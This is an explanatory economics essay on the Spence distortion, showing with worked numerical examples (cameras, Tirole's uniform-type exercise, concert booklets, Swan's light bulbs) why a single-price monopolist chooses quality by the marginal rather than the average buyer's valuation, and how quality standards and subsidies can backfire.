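# Marginal and average buyers in a monopolist's choice of quality

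## Why the marginal buyer sets a monopolist's quality

A monopolist, a seller without close competitors, sets its own price. A newspaper, a water company or a software firm in that position also decides how good its product will be. If it sells one version at one price, it earns from an improvement only what it can add to the price, and that depends on how much the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to not buying. The other buyers may value the improvement far more or far less. So, apart from any overcharging, quality can be too low or too high for the buyers and the seller taken together, and it is right only in special cases.

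Spence (1975) gave the classic analysis in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, and economists now call the error the Spence distortion. They have since applied the idea to newspapers, insurance and online platforms. It also bears on the newer question of how much a dominant AI developer would spend on safety if it spent only what its users would pay for.

In the simplest setting, each buyer takes one unit or none. A buyer's *willingness to pay* is the highest price at which they would still buy. The *marginal buyer* is indifferent between buying and not buying at the current price and quality, while an *inframarginal buyer* would still buy at a somewhat higher price. Economists compare the seller's choices with those of a hypothetical "social planner" who maximises total surplus, which is the buyers' total willingness to pay for the units they get minus the cost of supplying them. The price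 is not part of this sum because it only moves money from buyers to the seller.

### Three buyers and two upgrades

Suppose Ann would pay up to 10 for a camera, Ben 8 and Cara 6, and the basic model costs nothing to make. The seller only needs to consider those three prices, because at any price in between it could charge a little more without losing a buyer. At 10 it sells one camera and earns 10, at 8 it sells two and earns 16, and at 6 it sells three and earns 18. So it charges 6, and Cara is the marginal buyer. Ann pays 4 less than she was willing to and Ben pays 2 less, which together with the seller's 18 makes a total surplus of 24.

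Now the seller considers adding a better lens to every camera, at an extra cost of 2 each. It can't add the lens to only some of them. The lens would raise the most Ann would pay by 4, Ben by 2 and Cara by 1. The total gain of 7 exceeds the total cost of 6, so the lens would raise total surplus from 24 to 25.

The seller turns down the improvement because no price would raise its profit above the current 18. To keep Cara, it can raise the price by only 1, to 7, which adds 3 to revenue and 6 to costs, so profit falls to 15. If it charges 10, the most Ben would now pay, it loses Cara and makes two sales at a margin of 8, for a profit of 16. If it charges 14, it sells only to Ann and earns 12.

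Suppose instead that the upgrade is an automatic mode for beginners, which also costs 2 per camera. Ann has no use for it, Ben would pay 1 more and Cara 3 more. The mode is worth 4 in total and costs 6, so adding it would reduce total surplus from 24 to 22. But Ben and Cara would now both pay 9, and Ann would still pay 10. By charging 9, the seller could sell to all three at a margin of 7 each and earn 21. It would earn 18 without the mode, and only 8 if it added the mode but charged 10 and sold only to Ann, so it adds the mode and charges 9.

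| Profit from selling to | Ann only | Ann and Ben | all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic camera | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| With the better lens | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| With the automatic mode | 8 | no such price | 21 |

The seller gains 3 from adding the automatic mode, and the buyers together lose 5. Ann and Ben each pay 3 more, Ann for a mode she doesn't want and Ben for one he values at 1, while Cara comes out even. Ann and Ben still buy because each had enough surplus at the old price to absorb the loss, so how little they value the upgrade doesn't affect the seller's profit.

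Ann's enthusiasm for the lens likewise doesn't change the seller's decision. Even if the lens were worth 9 to her, the seller would leave it out, because selling to her alone at 19 would bring in 17 after costs, less than the 18 it earns without the lens. Yet the lens would then be worth 12 to the three buyers together and cost 6 to provide.

### The general result

The argument works for a large number of buyers as well as for three. The buyers are lined up in order of willingness to pay, highest first. The number who buy is q, and the quality of the product is s. P(q,s) is the price at which exactly q buyers buy quality s, so it is also the willingness to pay of the marginal buyer, who is at place q in the line. For any earlier place x, P(x,s) is the willingness to pay of the buyer at that place. C(q,s) is the total cost of supplying q units of quality s.

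Subscripts denote partial derivatives. P_s(x,s) is the rate at which buyer x's willingness to pay rises with quality, called the buyer's *valuation of quality*. C_s(q,s) is the rate at which the seller's total cost rises with quality. The derivation follows Tirole's standard textbook, *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988).

The seller's profit is q·P(q,s) − C(q,s). For a given number of buyers, the most profitable quality satisfies

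q·P_s(q,s) = C_s(q,s).

The right-hand side is the cost of the last small improvement in quality across all q units, and the left-hand side is the revenue from it. The left-hand side multiplies P_s(q,s), which describes only the marginal buyer, by the number of buyers because the seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose the seller raises quality by a small amount Δs. The marginal buyer is now willing to pay P_s(q,s)·Δs more. If the seller raises the price by exactly that much, the marginal buyer is still indifferent between buying and not buying, and the seller still has q buyers. All of them pay the increase, whatever the improvement is worth to them, so revenue rises by q·P_s(q,s)·Δs.

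The planner maximises total surplus, which is the willingness to pay of everyone who buys, added up along the line, minus cost. For the same number of buyers the planner's condition is

∫₀^q P_s(x,s) dx = C_s(q,s).

The cost side is the same for the planner as for the seller. The integral on the left adds up all the buyers' valuations of quality, from the keenest buyer at place 0 to the marginal one at place q. Dividing it by q gives the *average valuation*, so the left-hand side is q times the average valuation for the planner and q times the marginal buyer's valuation for the seller. The seller therefore chooses quality as if every customer valued it as the marginal customer does. For the better lens, the marginal valuation was 1 and the average 2⅓. For the automatic mode, the marginal valuation was 3 and the average 1⅓. Each feature cost 2 per camera, which is between its marginal and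 average valuations.

(The cost in these conditions can take any form. It can grow with each unit sold, like the lens, or it can be a *development cost*, which the seller pays once however many people buy. Total surplus, on the other hand, counts only the buyers and the seller. *External harm*, meaning harm to people who are not buyers of the product, appears in neither condition.)

Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, set the two conditions side by side in a way that makes the rule easy to read off. With q fixed, the effect of a little more quality on total surplus is the effect on profit plus the effect on buyers. The effect on buyers is

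q × (average valuation − marginal buyer's valuation),

because each buyer gains their own valuation of the improvement and pays the marginal buyer's. At the quality the seller has chosen, the effect on profit is zero, or the seller would have chosen differently. Only the effect on buyers remains. If the average valuation is above the marginal buyer's, a little more quality for the same customers would raise total surplus, and the seller is supplying too little. If the average is below, it is supplying too much, and if the two are equal the quality is right.

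Strictly, this applies only to small changes around the seller's choice. To conclude that the best quality for those q buyers lies above or below the seller's, we also need total surplus to have a single peak as quality rises. Zhang (2012), in *201 Notes*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Chicago, derives the single peak from the usual assumptions that each extra bit of quality is worth less to buyers and costs more to supply than the one before. Zhang also allows for several kinds of buyer at the margin at once, in which case the seller responds to the average of their valuations.

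### Liking the product and liking its quality

Ann would have paid more than the other two customers for the basic camera, the camera with the lens and the camera with the automatic mode. Yet she valued one of the improvements more than they did and the other not at all. How much someone values a product does not determine how much they value an improvement to it.

Someone who values a product highly may not care much about its quality, although the term "high-value customer" suggests both. A commuter without a car may value a railway highly, because there is no other way to get to work, but hardly care whether the seats are comfortable. Someone who could just as well drive may take the train only if the seats are comfortable. On that railway the marginal passenger cares more about comfort than the average one, so the company will spend too much on seats. If instead the commuters care a great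 deal about the seats and occasional travellers don't notice them, the company will spend too little.

*Monopoly*, Ellison's lecture slides for a course at MIT, presents a version of the model whose notation distinguishes the marginal buyer from the average buyer. Each buyer has a type θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and would pay v(s;θ) for one unit of quality s. Ellison assumes that v rises with θ, so higher types would pay more for the same product. If the seller sells to a share q of the population, it sells to the types from 1−q up to 1, and the price is v(s;1−q), the most that the lowest of these types, the marginal buyer, would pay. With a constant unit cost c(s), the seller raises quality until v_s(s;1−q), the amount the marginal buyer would pay for a little more quality, equals c′(s), the cost of adding it to one unit.

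The argument does not require v_s, the valuation of quality, to rise with θ as v does. If v_s rises with θ, the buyers above the margin care more about quality than the marginal buyer, and quality is too low for the buyers served. If v_s falls with θ, quality is too high for them. If v_s is the same for everyone, the seller chooses the right quality for the buyers it has. In particular, as Ellison notes, there is no distortion when all buyers are identical, since the marginal buyer is then also the average one.

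The same test can be stated in terms of the demand curve, using the cross-derivative P_qs, which measures how the valuation of quality changes as one moves down the curve from keener to less keen buyers. If P_qs is negative all the way along, the marginal buyer values quality less than anyone else who buys, so the average valuation is higher and quality is too low. If it is positive all the way along, quality is too high. Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, objects that this condition is demanding and many realistic demand curves don't meet it, and that nobody observes the valuations of inframarginal buyers. The first objection is a fair criticism of the shortcut of checking the sign of P_qs, but not of the underlying rule of comparing average and marginal valuations, since the average can exceed the marginal even if valuations rise and fall along the curve. The second objection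 is more serious, and it goes back to the paper that started the subject.

### What prices leave out

For Spence, the market fails because prices cannot show what quality is worth to inframarginal buyers. If the camera seller tries out the lens and adjusts the price until sales are back at three, it learns that Cara would pay 1 more, but nothing about what the lens is worth to Ann. To find out that it is worth 4 to her, rather than 1 or 9, the seller would have to offer both versions at prices of 10 and above and see when she stops buying each one. Ben and Cara would mostly not buy at those prices, so a profit-seeking seller has no reason to charge that much.

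Even if the seller knew Ann's valuation exactly, it would still decline the lens as long as it had to charge all three buyers the same price. It would fit the lens if it could charge each buyer their own maximum, because it would then collect the full 7 for an outlay of 6. Tirole makes the general point for new products that a seller able to set a perfect price for each customer captures the whole surplus, and so has every reason to create it. The missing information mainly hinders anyone trying to correct the seller from outside, such as a regulator, who needs the average valuation but can observe only the marginal one.

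A year after Spence's paper, Eytan Sheshinski published a parallel analysis in *Economica*. He observed that economists had a well-developed theory of prices and quantities but nothing comparable for the product features a firm can alter, such as reliability, durability and access to servicing, or the frequency, speed, comfort and safety of transport. He compared a monopolist's quality and quantity with the socially best ones, then examined how various kinds of regulation would affect the monopolist's choices.

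Sheshinski justifies using surplus to measure welfare on the grounds that all consumers are identical. The distortion can still arise because these consumers choose how many units to buy. P_s(x,s) is then what better quality adds to the value of unit x, counting from the first unit a consumer would buy to the last. Better quality may add more or less to the first unit than to the last, but the seller can charge only for what it adds to the last. The mathematics is the same as with a line of different people buying one unit each.

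Sibly argues that demand curves can miss part of the value of quality, a criticism that applies only to this many-units version. A household may value high water pressure because the fire brigade might need it one day, regardless of how much water the household uses. Better pressure then benefits the household without making it buy more water at a given price, so the area under the demand curve understates the benefit. The problem mostly goes away where each buyer takes one unit or none. A benefit that people get only by buying is already in their willingness to pay, while one they get without buying is an external benefit and needs to be counted separately.

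### The number of buyers also moves

The comparisons so far have been between a seller and a planner with the same number of buyers, q. The *conditional optimum* is the quality that maximises total surplus at a fixed q, and the Spence distortion is the gap between it and the seller's quality. The *full optimum* is the combination of quality and number of buyers that maximises total surplus. The two optima usually differ, but they coincide in the camera example because the seller of the basic model already serves everybody.

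The planner and the seller also choose different quantities, q. The planner adds buyers until the last one's willingness to pay just covers the cost of serving them, P(q,s) = C_q(q,s). The seller has to lower the price for everyone to attract one more buyer, so it stops earlier, where P(q,s) + q·P_q(q,s) = C_q(q,s). Because the extra term is negative, the seller serves fewer people at a given quality s. Its marginal buyer therefore differs from the planner's, and the average valuation is taken over a different group of buyers. Ellison points out that this second effect often pushes the comparison of qualities in the opposite direction from the first.

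Tirole states the rule about too little and too much quality "for a given output", and asks whether the monopolist's quality should be compared with the best quality at that output or with the full optimum, in which output can also change. The answer depends on the decision being made. Replacing a private monopoly with an organisation run for the public good would change both quality and output, so the full optimum is the right comparison. If the monopoly will stay and the question is whether to change its quality slightly with a subsidy or a minimum standard, the comparison at a given output is closer to what matters, provided the intervention doesn't lead the seller to cut the number of buyers.

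That condition can fail in the simplest case. Suppose a law requires the camera seller to fit the better lens but doesn't regulate the price. The lens passes the conditional test, since it adds 7 in value for 6 in cost if all three buyers still buy. But the seller does best by charging 10 and losing Cara as a buyer, which yields a profit of 16 instead of 15 (middle row of the table). Ann and Ben get cameras worth 14 and 10 to them, at a total cost of 4. Total surplus falls from 24 to 20 because Cara no longer buys.

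When both quantity and quality can differ from the planner's choices, few comparisons are certain. Suppose the valuation of quality falls steadily along the line of buyers, so that quality is too low at the seller's own q. According to Amir and colleagues, Sheshinski could rule out only one outcome, in which the seller charges less than the planner and supplies higher quality. The other three combinations of price and quality remain possible, including the odd one in which the monopolist charges less and supplies lower quality. Spence and Sheshinski both knew that a monopolist might sell more than the planner would, but neither gave an example.

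In an example from Amir and colleagues, the number of units sold at price p and quality s is p^(−(1+1/s)), and each unit costs s² to make. If quality can be anywhere between 1 and 3, the monopolist does best with quality 1 at a price of 2. The planner would choose quality 3 and charge the unit cost of 9. The monopolist sells more than four times as many units as the planner would, at less than a quarter of the price, but the market still performs badly because the product is far worse than the one the keenest buyers would have paid for.

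Specialists can also confuse the two comparisons. Weyl (2010), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, extended Spence's reasoning to platforms, where users value the presence of other users. On this account, a platform considers what additional users are worth to its marginal users and ignores what they are worth to the rest. The resulting Spence distortion helps explain why platform prices may be too high or too low. Tan and Wright (2018), in a comment with the same main title, showed that the key formulas comparing private and socially optimal prices were misstated. Correctly interpreted, the formulas describe the platform's incentive to change a price slightly from its current level. The total gap between its prices and the socially optimal ones can be very different.

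## When the keenest buyers also care most about quality

In the most widely used model of quality, the people who would pay most for a product would also pay most to have it improved. Each buyer has a type θ, a positive number, and someone who buys quality s at price p comes out ahead by

θs − p.

Someone who doesn't buy gets zero, so a buyer's willingness to pay is θs. For broadband, for example, s could be the speed. A household that works from home has a high θ and would pay a lot for a connection and a lot to make it faster. A household that checks its email twice a week would pay little for either. All households prefer more speed to less and differ only in how much they value it.

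A buyer's type θ is the amount they would pay for one more unit of quality. Tirole gives a second interpretation, in which everyone enjoys the product equally but some have more money. Suppose a person with income I who buys gets u(I − p) + s, where u is the utility of the money left over. If the price is small compared with income, this is roughly u(I) − u′(I)·p + s. Not buying gives u(I), so the gain from buying is s − u′(I)·p. Dividing by u′(I) to express the gain in money gives θs − p, with θ = 1/u′(I). An extra pound matters less to the rich, so they have a low u′(I) and a high θ. On this interpretation the marginal buyer is the poorest customer, and the seller chooses quality according to what that customer would pay for more of it.

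### Too little quality for the buyers served

Let F(θ) be the share of the population with a type below θ, and count the whole population as 1. At price p, everyone with θ above p/s buys. If q people buy, the marginal buyer is the one with exactly q of the population above them, whose type is F⁻¹(1−q). The price is that type times the quality:

P(q,s) = s·F⁻¹(1−q).

Raising s by one unit raises this price by F⁻¹(1−q), the marginal buyer's type. The average valuation is the average type of everyone who buys. Every buyer's type is at least as high as the marginal buyer's, because anyone with a lower type would not buy. So the average valuation is above the marginal valuation unless all buyers have the same type.

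This proof by Tirole works for any distribution of types, so the seller's quality is always below the conditional optimum unless its buyers are all alike.

### An example in which the quality is right anyway

Tirole follows the proof with an exercise in which the seller nevertheless supplies the quality a planner would choose. Buyers' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a good of quality s costs s²/2 per unit to make. The price at which q people buy is s(1−q). The marginal buyer values quality at 1−q, and the average buyer values it at 1−q/2, halfway between the marginal type and the top type. The marginal cost of quality is s for each unit produced.

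The seller sets that rate equal to the marginal valuation, so s = 1−q. It also expands sales until the revenue from one more buyer, s(1−2q), equals the unit cost s²/2, which gives 1−2q = s/2. These equations give q = 1/3 and s = 2/3. The price is 4/9, twice the unit cost of 2/9.

The planner sets quality by the average valuation, so s = 1−q/2, and adds buyers until the last one's willingness to pay equals the unit cost, so 1−q = s/2. The solution is q = 2/3 and s = 2/3. The monopolist offers the same quality as the planner but serves half as many people at twice the price. Total surplus under the monopolist is 1/9, or about 0.111, which is three quarters of the 0.148 at the full optimum.

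The conditional optimum instead holds the number of buyers at 1/3, so the buyers are the types from 2/3 to 1. Their average valuation is 5/6, so the best quality for them is 5/6, above the 2/3 they get.

The seller bases quality on the marginal buyer's valuation rather than the average, and serves fewer customers than the planner would. Here the effects of these two differences on quality cancel. Using the average valuation of the seller's customers would raise quality from 2/3 to 5/6. Also serving the types between 1/3 and 2/3, as the planner would, would lower the average and bring quality back to 2/3. The seller and the planner choose the same quality because the planner's average buyer is the same type as the seller's marginal buyer.

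The match doesn't depend on the unit cost being s²/2. At any quality, there is a type whose willingness to pay just covers the unit cost. With types spread evenly, a monopolist serves only the upper half of the range between that type and the top, so its marginal buyer is at the midpoint. The planner serves the whole range, so its average buyer is at the midpoint too. The effects would not cancel, however, if the seller paid for quality only once, regardless of how many units it sold.

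Miyashita (2026), in *Characteristics Design*, finds a similar match for a firm that designs several products at once and sells them to a representative consumer. The consumer's quadratic preferences make demand linear, as evenly spread types do. The firm chooses the same mix of features as the planner but produces half as much. This result is related to Tirole's but does not generalise it, because the firm chooses which features to offer rather than how much quality to provide.

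With other distributions, the seller's quality can be above or below the full optimum. Suppose four people in ten have θ = 2 and the rest have θ = 1, with the same unit cost of s²/2. To sell to everyone, the seller would choose quality 1 at a price of 1 and earn 0.5. It earns more, 0.8, by selling only to the keen buyers at quality 2 and a price of 4. A planner restricted to one version would serve everybody at quality 1.4, the average θ, and total surplus would be 0.98 instead of 0.8. The monopolist's quality is exactly right for its own buyers, who are all alike, but it is higher than the quality that would be best if everyone were served.

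### What happens if a regulator raises quality

In the example with evenly spread types, suppose a regulator sees that quality is below the conditional optimum and orders the seller to supply a quality of 5/6, but leaves it free to set its price. If the seller kept serving a third of the population, total surplus would rise from 0.111 to about 0.116.

But the seller would not go on serving a third of buyers. The better product costs 0.125 more to make (0.347 instead of 0.222), while the old marginal buyer, with θ = 2/3, values the improvement at only 0.111, so that buyer is less profitable to keep. The seller's condition for the number of buyers, 1−2q = s/2, gives q = 7/24 when s is 5/6. The price rises to 0.590, and total surplus falls to about 0.106.

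| | Quality | Share served | Price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's own choice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Quality 5/6, same buyers | 5/6 | 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.116 |
| Quality 5/6, seller sets the price | 5/6 | 7/24 | 0.590 | 0.106 |
| Full optimum | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.148 |

Only one person in 24 stops buying, but each of them valued the product at well above the cost of serving them. Losing them reduces surplus by 0.009, about twice what the improvement would have added if they had stayed. The seller's profit and the buyers' combined surplus both fall. The keenest buyers, those with types above 7/8, gain because the extra speed or comfort is worth more to them than the rise in price. The rest either pay more for the improvement than it is worth to them or stop buying.

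A less demanding standard would not help. When the seller sets the price, total surplus at quality s is 3s(2−s)²/32. This is highest at s = 2/3, the quality the seller had already chosen, so even a small increase slightly reduces it. Tirole's remark that a small increase from the monopolist's quality would benefit society holds in this exercise only if the number of buyers doesn't change.

As with the compulsory camera lens, an average valuation above the marginal buyer's is not enough to justify forcing quality up.

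A subsidy for each sale looks more promising, since the monopolist's main failing here is that it serves too few people. A payment of 0.1 per unit raises the share served from 0.33 to about 0.46 and total surplus to about 0.124. But the new marginal buyer has a lower type, so the seller cuts quality from 0.67 to about 0.54. The seller's original quality matched the full optimum only because its output was too low, so correcting the output makes quality too low. Amir and colleagues, adapting earlier work by the economists Ebert and von dem Hagen, conclude that reaching the full optimum always takes a subsidy on consumption, together with a tax or a subsidy on quality depending on the market, which in this case would have to be a subsidy.

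### When better quality means a higher price

The imposed standard backfired because the seller raised its price by more than the improvement was worth to the marginal buyer. If a monopolist held or lowered its price when quality rose, it would gain buyers, and this problem would not arise. So it helps to know when a monopolist's price rises with quality.

A planner charges the unit cost, so the planner's price always rises with quality if better quality costs more to make. For a monopolist, let D(p,s) be the number of people who buy quality s at price p. Amir and colleagues show that the monopolist's price rises with quality if the logarithm of D has a positive cross-derivative in p and s, a property known as log-supermodularity. This means that demand becomes less elastic as quality improves, so a 1 per cent price rise drives away a smaller percentage of the customers for a good product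 than for a poor one. Most of the demand curves economists commonly use meet the condition, at least as a borderline case, and the one in Tirole's exercise meets it strictly. Because higher quality also raises costs, the price can rise even where the condition fails.

The price can also fall as quality rises. In one example from Amir and colleagues, quality s runs from 0 to 1, demand at price p is 1/(p − s + 1)², and the unit cost is s/4. The monopolist's most profitable price is then 1 − s/2. Over that range of quality, the unit cost rises from 0 to 1/4, the price falls from 1 to 1/2, and sales grow sixteenfold. Higher quality makes demand so much more sensitive to price that the seller earns more by cutting the price and selling more units. Amir and colleagues doubt that such cases are common, since demand has to become much more elastic as quality rises.

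When the price rises, the number of buyers falls if the increase is more than the marginal buyer would pay for the improvement, and grows if it is less. The condition is therefore more useful for recognising the rare case where a quality standard is safe than for predicting how much harm one would do in an ordinary case.

### How much of the surplus the seller can capture

The same paper compares the monopolist's quality with the full optimum for demand curves whose elasticity depends on quality but not on price. If demand becomes less elastic as quality rises, the monopolist's quality is too low. If it becomes more elastic, quality is too high, and if the elasticity doesn't change, quality is optimal. The original version of this result is Spence's.

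We can see why by treating the seller's profit as a share of attainable surplus, which is the total surplus at a given quality if price equaled unit cost. The planner picks the quality that maximizes attainable surplus, while the seller picks the quality that maximizes its share times that surplus. If the share is the same at every quality, they pick the same quality. If the share shrinks as quality rises, the seller picks a lower quality than the planner.

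With constant-elasticity demand, the share of the surplus that the seller captures depends only on the elasticity. The share is about 32 per cent at an elasticity of 4, 25 per cent at 2 and 19 per cent at 1.5. Tirole also notes that a monopolist can capture more of the surplus when demand is more elastic. So a seller whose improvements make customers less sensitive to price captures a shrinking fraction of the surplus those improvements create, and it invests too little in them.

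The idea of a changing share also explains Tirole's exercise. With evenly spread types, profit is half the attainable surplus at every quality, so the seller and the planner choose the same quality. Demand becomes less elastic at any given price as quality rises, so by the elasticity test quality should be too low, but it is not. The test therefore can't be applied to demand curves outside the class for which Spence stated it.

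Amir and colleagues found that even within that class, the test applies only if the monopolist's choice is neither the lowest nor the highest feasible quality, a condition Spence had left out. In one of their examples, demand becomes less elastic as quality rises, so by the test the monopolist should supply too little quality. But the monopolist and the planner both choose the highest feasible quality, and the only distortion is that the monopolist charges too much.

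In a 2026 article in the journal *Games*, Gayer reaches a similar result for buyers who differ only in their taste for quality. The monopolist can offer several versions at different prices, but in the linear case it offers only one, at the highest feasible quality. Welfare is then maximized if and only if the monopolist serves the whole market.

In a variation on Tirole's exercise, the seller can end up choosing the highest possible quality. Suppose each unit costs ks instead of s²/2, so that cost rises in proportion to quality. For any set of buyers, profit and total surplus are then both proportional to s, so if the product is worth selling, the highest possible quality maximizes both. The average buyer still values quality more than the marginal buyer does, but this doesn't affect quality because it is already at its maximum. The only inefficiency that can remain is that the seller prices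 some people out.

Lambertini (1998), in *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?*, also considers a monopolist selling several versions of a product and finds that the distortion depends on how many people it serves. When the monopolist restricts output, it offers the socially optimal qualities, but its prices steer buyers to the wrong versions. When the market is rich enough for it to sell as much as a planner would, every version except the best is below the socially optimal quality.

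A similar split appears with a single version if we go back to the market with two types and suppose that only two people in ten have θ = 2. The seller now serves everyone, at quality 1 and a price of 1, because this earns 0.5 and selling to the keen buyers alone would earn 0.4. The planner would also serve everyone, but at quality 1.2. An imposed standard of 1.2 works as intended here. The seller still serves everyone, since that earns 0.48 against 0.34 from the keen buyers alone. It raises the price by 0.2, which is what the improvement is worth to the less keen buyers, so they are no worse off. The keen buyers gain 0.2 each, and total surplus rises from 0.70 to 0.72.

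## Concert booklets and light bulbs: too much quality, or the right amount

The households that would pay most for broadband would also pay most to make it faster. A concert hall can face the opposite pattern. Tirole imagines a hall without competitors that gives its audience booklets explaining the music and introducing the conductor. The keenest listeners may already own books about music, so they gain little from a booklet. People who are less sure they want to come benefit more.

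In Tirole's model, a listener of type θ would pay

θ + (1 − θ)s

for a ticket, where s is the quality of the booklets, between 0 and 1. The concert alone is worth θ. The listener's valuation of quality is 1 − θ, so it is lowest for the keenest listeners. They would still pay the most for a ticket as long as s is below 1. If the hall sells q tickets, they go to the q keenest people, and the marginal listener has type 1 − q.

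Tirole puts no numbers on the example. Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, booklets of quality s cost s² per listener, and the hall has no other costs. The price at which q people come is then

P(q,s) = 1 − q + qs.

The marginal listener values quality at q and the keenest listener values it at 0, so the average valuation is q/2. The marginal cost of quality is 2s per listener.

The hall sets this cost equal to the marginal listener's valuation, so s = q/2. It also sells tickets until the revenue from one more listener, 1 − 2q + 2qs, equals the cost of that listener's booklet, s². Substituting s = q/2 gives 1 − 2q + ¾q² = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 2/3. The hall therefore sells tickets to two-thirds of the population at a price of 5/9, with booklets of quality 1/3.

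For the same audience, a planner would set 2s equal to the average valuation, 1/3. This gives a conditional optimum of 1/6, half the quality that the hall provides. A booklet of quality 1/3 costs 1/9 and is worth 1/9 to the average listener, so printing none would leave total surplus unchanged if the same people came anyway.

At the full optimum, everyone attends, because even a listener with θ = 0 would pay s for a concert with booklets, which is more than the s² it costs to serve them. The average valuation of quality across the population is 1/2, so the best quality is 1/4. The planner's larger audience includes people who value booklets more than the hall's customers do, which raises the best quality from 1/6 to 1/4. That is still below the hall's 1/3, so its booklets are too good on both comparisons.

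| | Quality | Share served | Price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's own choice | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Quality 1/6, same audience | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.463 |
| Quality 1/6, hall sets the price | 1/6 | 7/12 | 0.514 | 0.425 |
| Full optimum | 1/4 | everyone | 0.250 or less | 0.563 |

A regulator who capped quality at 1/6 but let the hall set its price would still reduce total surplus. The hall would cut its price by only 0.042, while the old marginal listener would lose 0.111 from the poorer booklets and stop coming. Listeners with types above 3/4 would gain, because the price cut would exceed their loss from the poorer booklets. But the audience would shrink from 2/3 to 7/12.

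No other cap would help either. When the demand curve is a straight line and the unit cost doesn't depend on the number of units sold, a seller that sets its own price gets two-thirds of total surplus as profit, provided it has not already sold to every buyer. The quality that maximizes its profit therefore also gives the most total surplus achievable by controlling quality alone. For the same reason, no quality standard could help in the exercise with a unit cost of s²/2.

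### How much depends on the missing listeners

The comparison with the full optimum is less robust than the comparison that holds the audience fixed. In the example, the planner's quality is below the hall's only because there are no more listeners to admit. Suppose the population also included people with types between 0 and −1/3, spread just as evenly, who would come only if the booklets were good enough. The hall would make the same choice as before. The planner would admit all the newcomers, the average valuation would rise to 2/3, and the best quality would be 1/3, the same as the hall's.

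The hall's quality can even be too low. Suppose half the population has θ = 1 and the other half θ = 0.2, again with a cost of s². The keen half has no use for booklets, so the hall can print none, sell only to them at a price of 1, and earn 0.5. Selling to everyone would earn it at most 0.36. A planner would admit everyone and print booklets of quality 0.2, raising total surplus from 0.5 to 0.64. Tirole notes that a planner would want to reach less keen listeners and so might provide more services than the monopolist.

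### When buyers agree about quality

Customers often blame a bad product on the seller's monopoly. In the lecture that accompanies the slides, Ellison (2022) mentions the complaint that Microsoft has no reason to improve Windows because people have to buy it anyway. Ellison replies that a profit-maximising monopolist should do fairly well on quality, since it can charge for any improvement the marginal buyer would pay for.

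A monopolist chooses the socially best quality if all buyers are identical and each takes one unit. The marginal and average valuations then coincide, and, as Ellison adds, the seller has no reason to restrict its sales, since at any price everybody buys or nobody does. It serves the same people as the planner would, so its quality also matches the full optimum. Economists often make buyers identical to keep a model simple, and Ellison points out that in doing so they assume the monopolist will choose the socially best quality.

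The result holds only if each consumer can buy at most one unit. The identical consumers in Sheshinski's analysis could buy more. If identical listeners chose how many concerts to attend, and better booklets added more to the value of the last concert they chose than to the value of earlier ones, the hall would still print booklets that were too good for the number of tickets it sold.

Buyers who would pay different amounts for a product can still value an improvement equally. Tirole's example is delivery. Suppose the buyers of the basic camera, Ann, Ben and Cara, each pay 3 in postage on top of its price of 6. If the seller included delivery, each would be willing to pay the seller 3 more.

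If the seller can post a camera for 2, it includes delivery and charges 9. Its profit rises from 18 to 21, and the buyers are as well off as before. If postage costs the seller 4, it leaves delivery to the buyers. A planner would do the same in both cases. If postage costs the seller exactly 3, including delivery is the same as cutting the price by 3, which is the case Tirole describes. The distortion can return if postage depends on where people live, because the marginal buyer's postage may then differ from the average buyer's.

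### Why a monopolist's light bulbs can last long enough

The economist Peter Swan showed in 1970 that, under certain conditions, a monopolist has no reason to make light bulbs that burn out quickly just so that people have to buy more of them.

In Tirole's version of the argument, a bulb lasts s hours and costs c(s) to make, and customers care only about how many hours of light they get. With q bulbs they get h = qs hours. Let p(h) be the most they would pay for an extra hour when they buy h hours in total, so that one bulb sells for s·p(h). Supplying h hours takes h/s bulbs, which cost h·c(s)/s. Then

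profit = h·p(h) − h·c(s)/s,

total surplus = ∫₀^h p(z) dz − h·c(s)/s.

In both expressions, durability affects only c(s)/s, the cost of an hour of light. The monopolist and the planner therefore both choose the bulb with the lowest cost per hour, however many hours of light each sells. The monopolist still charges too much for light and sells too little of it.

Suppose a bulb that lasts 1,000 hours costs 1.00 to make and one that lasts 2,000 hours costs 1.50. If the monopolist switches to the longer-lasting bulb, it sells half as many bulbs at twice the price. Its revenue stays the same, but the cost of 1,000 hours of light falls from 1.00 to 0.75.

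The theorem depends on customers treating two one-year bulbs as a perfect substitute for one two-year bulb. They won't if they need a ladder to change a bulb. The theorem also requires production cost to be proportional to the number of bulbs. If designing a durable bulb has a large development cost, the best durability depends on how many hours of light the seller expects to sell, and a monopolist sells fewer than a planner would.

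*Examining Skewed Quality* (Sibly 2007) relaxes the cost condition slightly by letting total cost also rise with some power of the number of items, multiplied by a function of quality. But *Ramsey Prices and Qualities* (Sibly 2004) shows that the theorem generally fails if customers perceive quality differently. The cheapest way to satisfy them then depends on how much each group buys, and a monopolist's mix of customers usually differs from a planner's.

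Swan's result is about the full optimum, but the Spence distortion is still present when the number of bulbs is held fixed. Making the bulbs last longer is then the only way to supply more light, and the monopolist sets durability below the conditional optimum for that number. The average valuation of durability is p(h), while the marginal valuation is p(h) + h·p′(h), which is lower because p falls as h rises. A planner who could also change the number would supply the extra light by making more bulbs of the same durability.

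The derivation also leaves out time. A seller of durable goods competes with its own later sales, because customers can wait for the price to fall. In Ellison's two-period example, the product costs nothing to make, and customers value each period's use at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller that can commit to its future price charges 1 at the start, sells nothing later and earns 0.50. If the seller can't commit, customers expect a price cut, and it earns at most 0.45, by charging 0.90 and then 0.30.

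If the product wore out after one period, the seller could charge 0.50 in each period and earn 0.50 again. It would prefer this short-lived version even though a lasting one costs no more to make. So the suspicion that sellers make bulbs burn out too soon can be right if the seller cannot make a credible promise about its prices.

### Charging each buyer a different price

The last way to remove the distortion is to charge each buyer the most they would pay, instead of a single price. The camera seller would then fit the better lens, and the concert hall in the numerical example would admit everyone, provide booklets of quality 1/4 and earn 0.563. The listeners would get no surplus.

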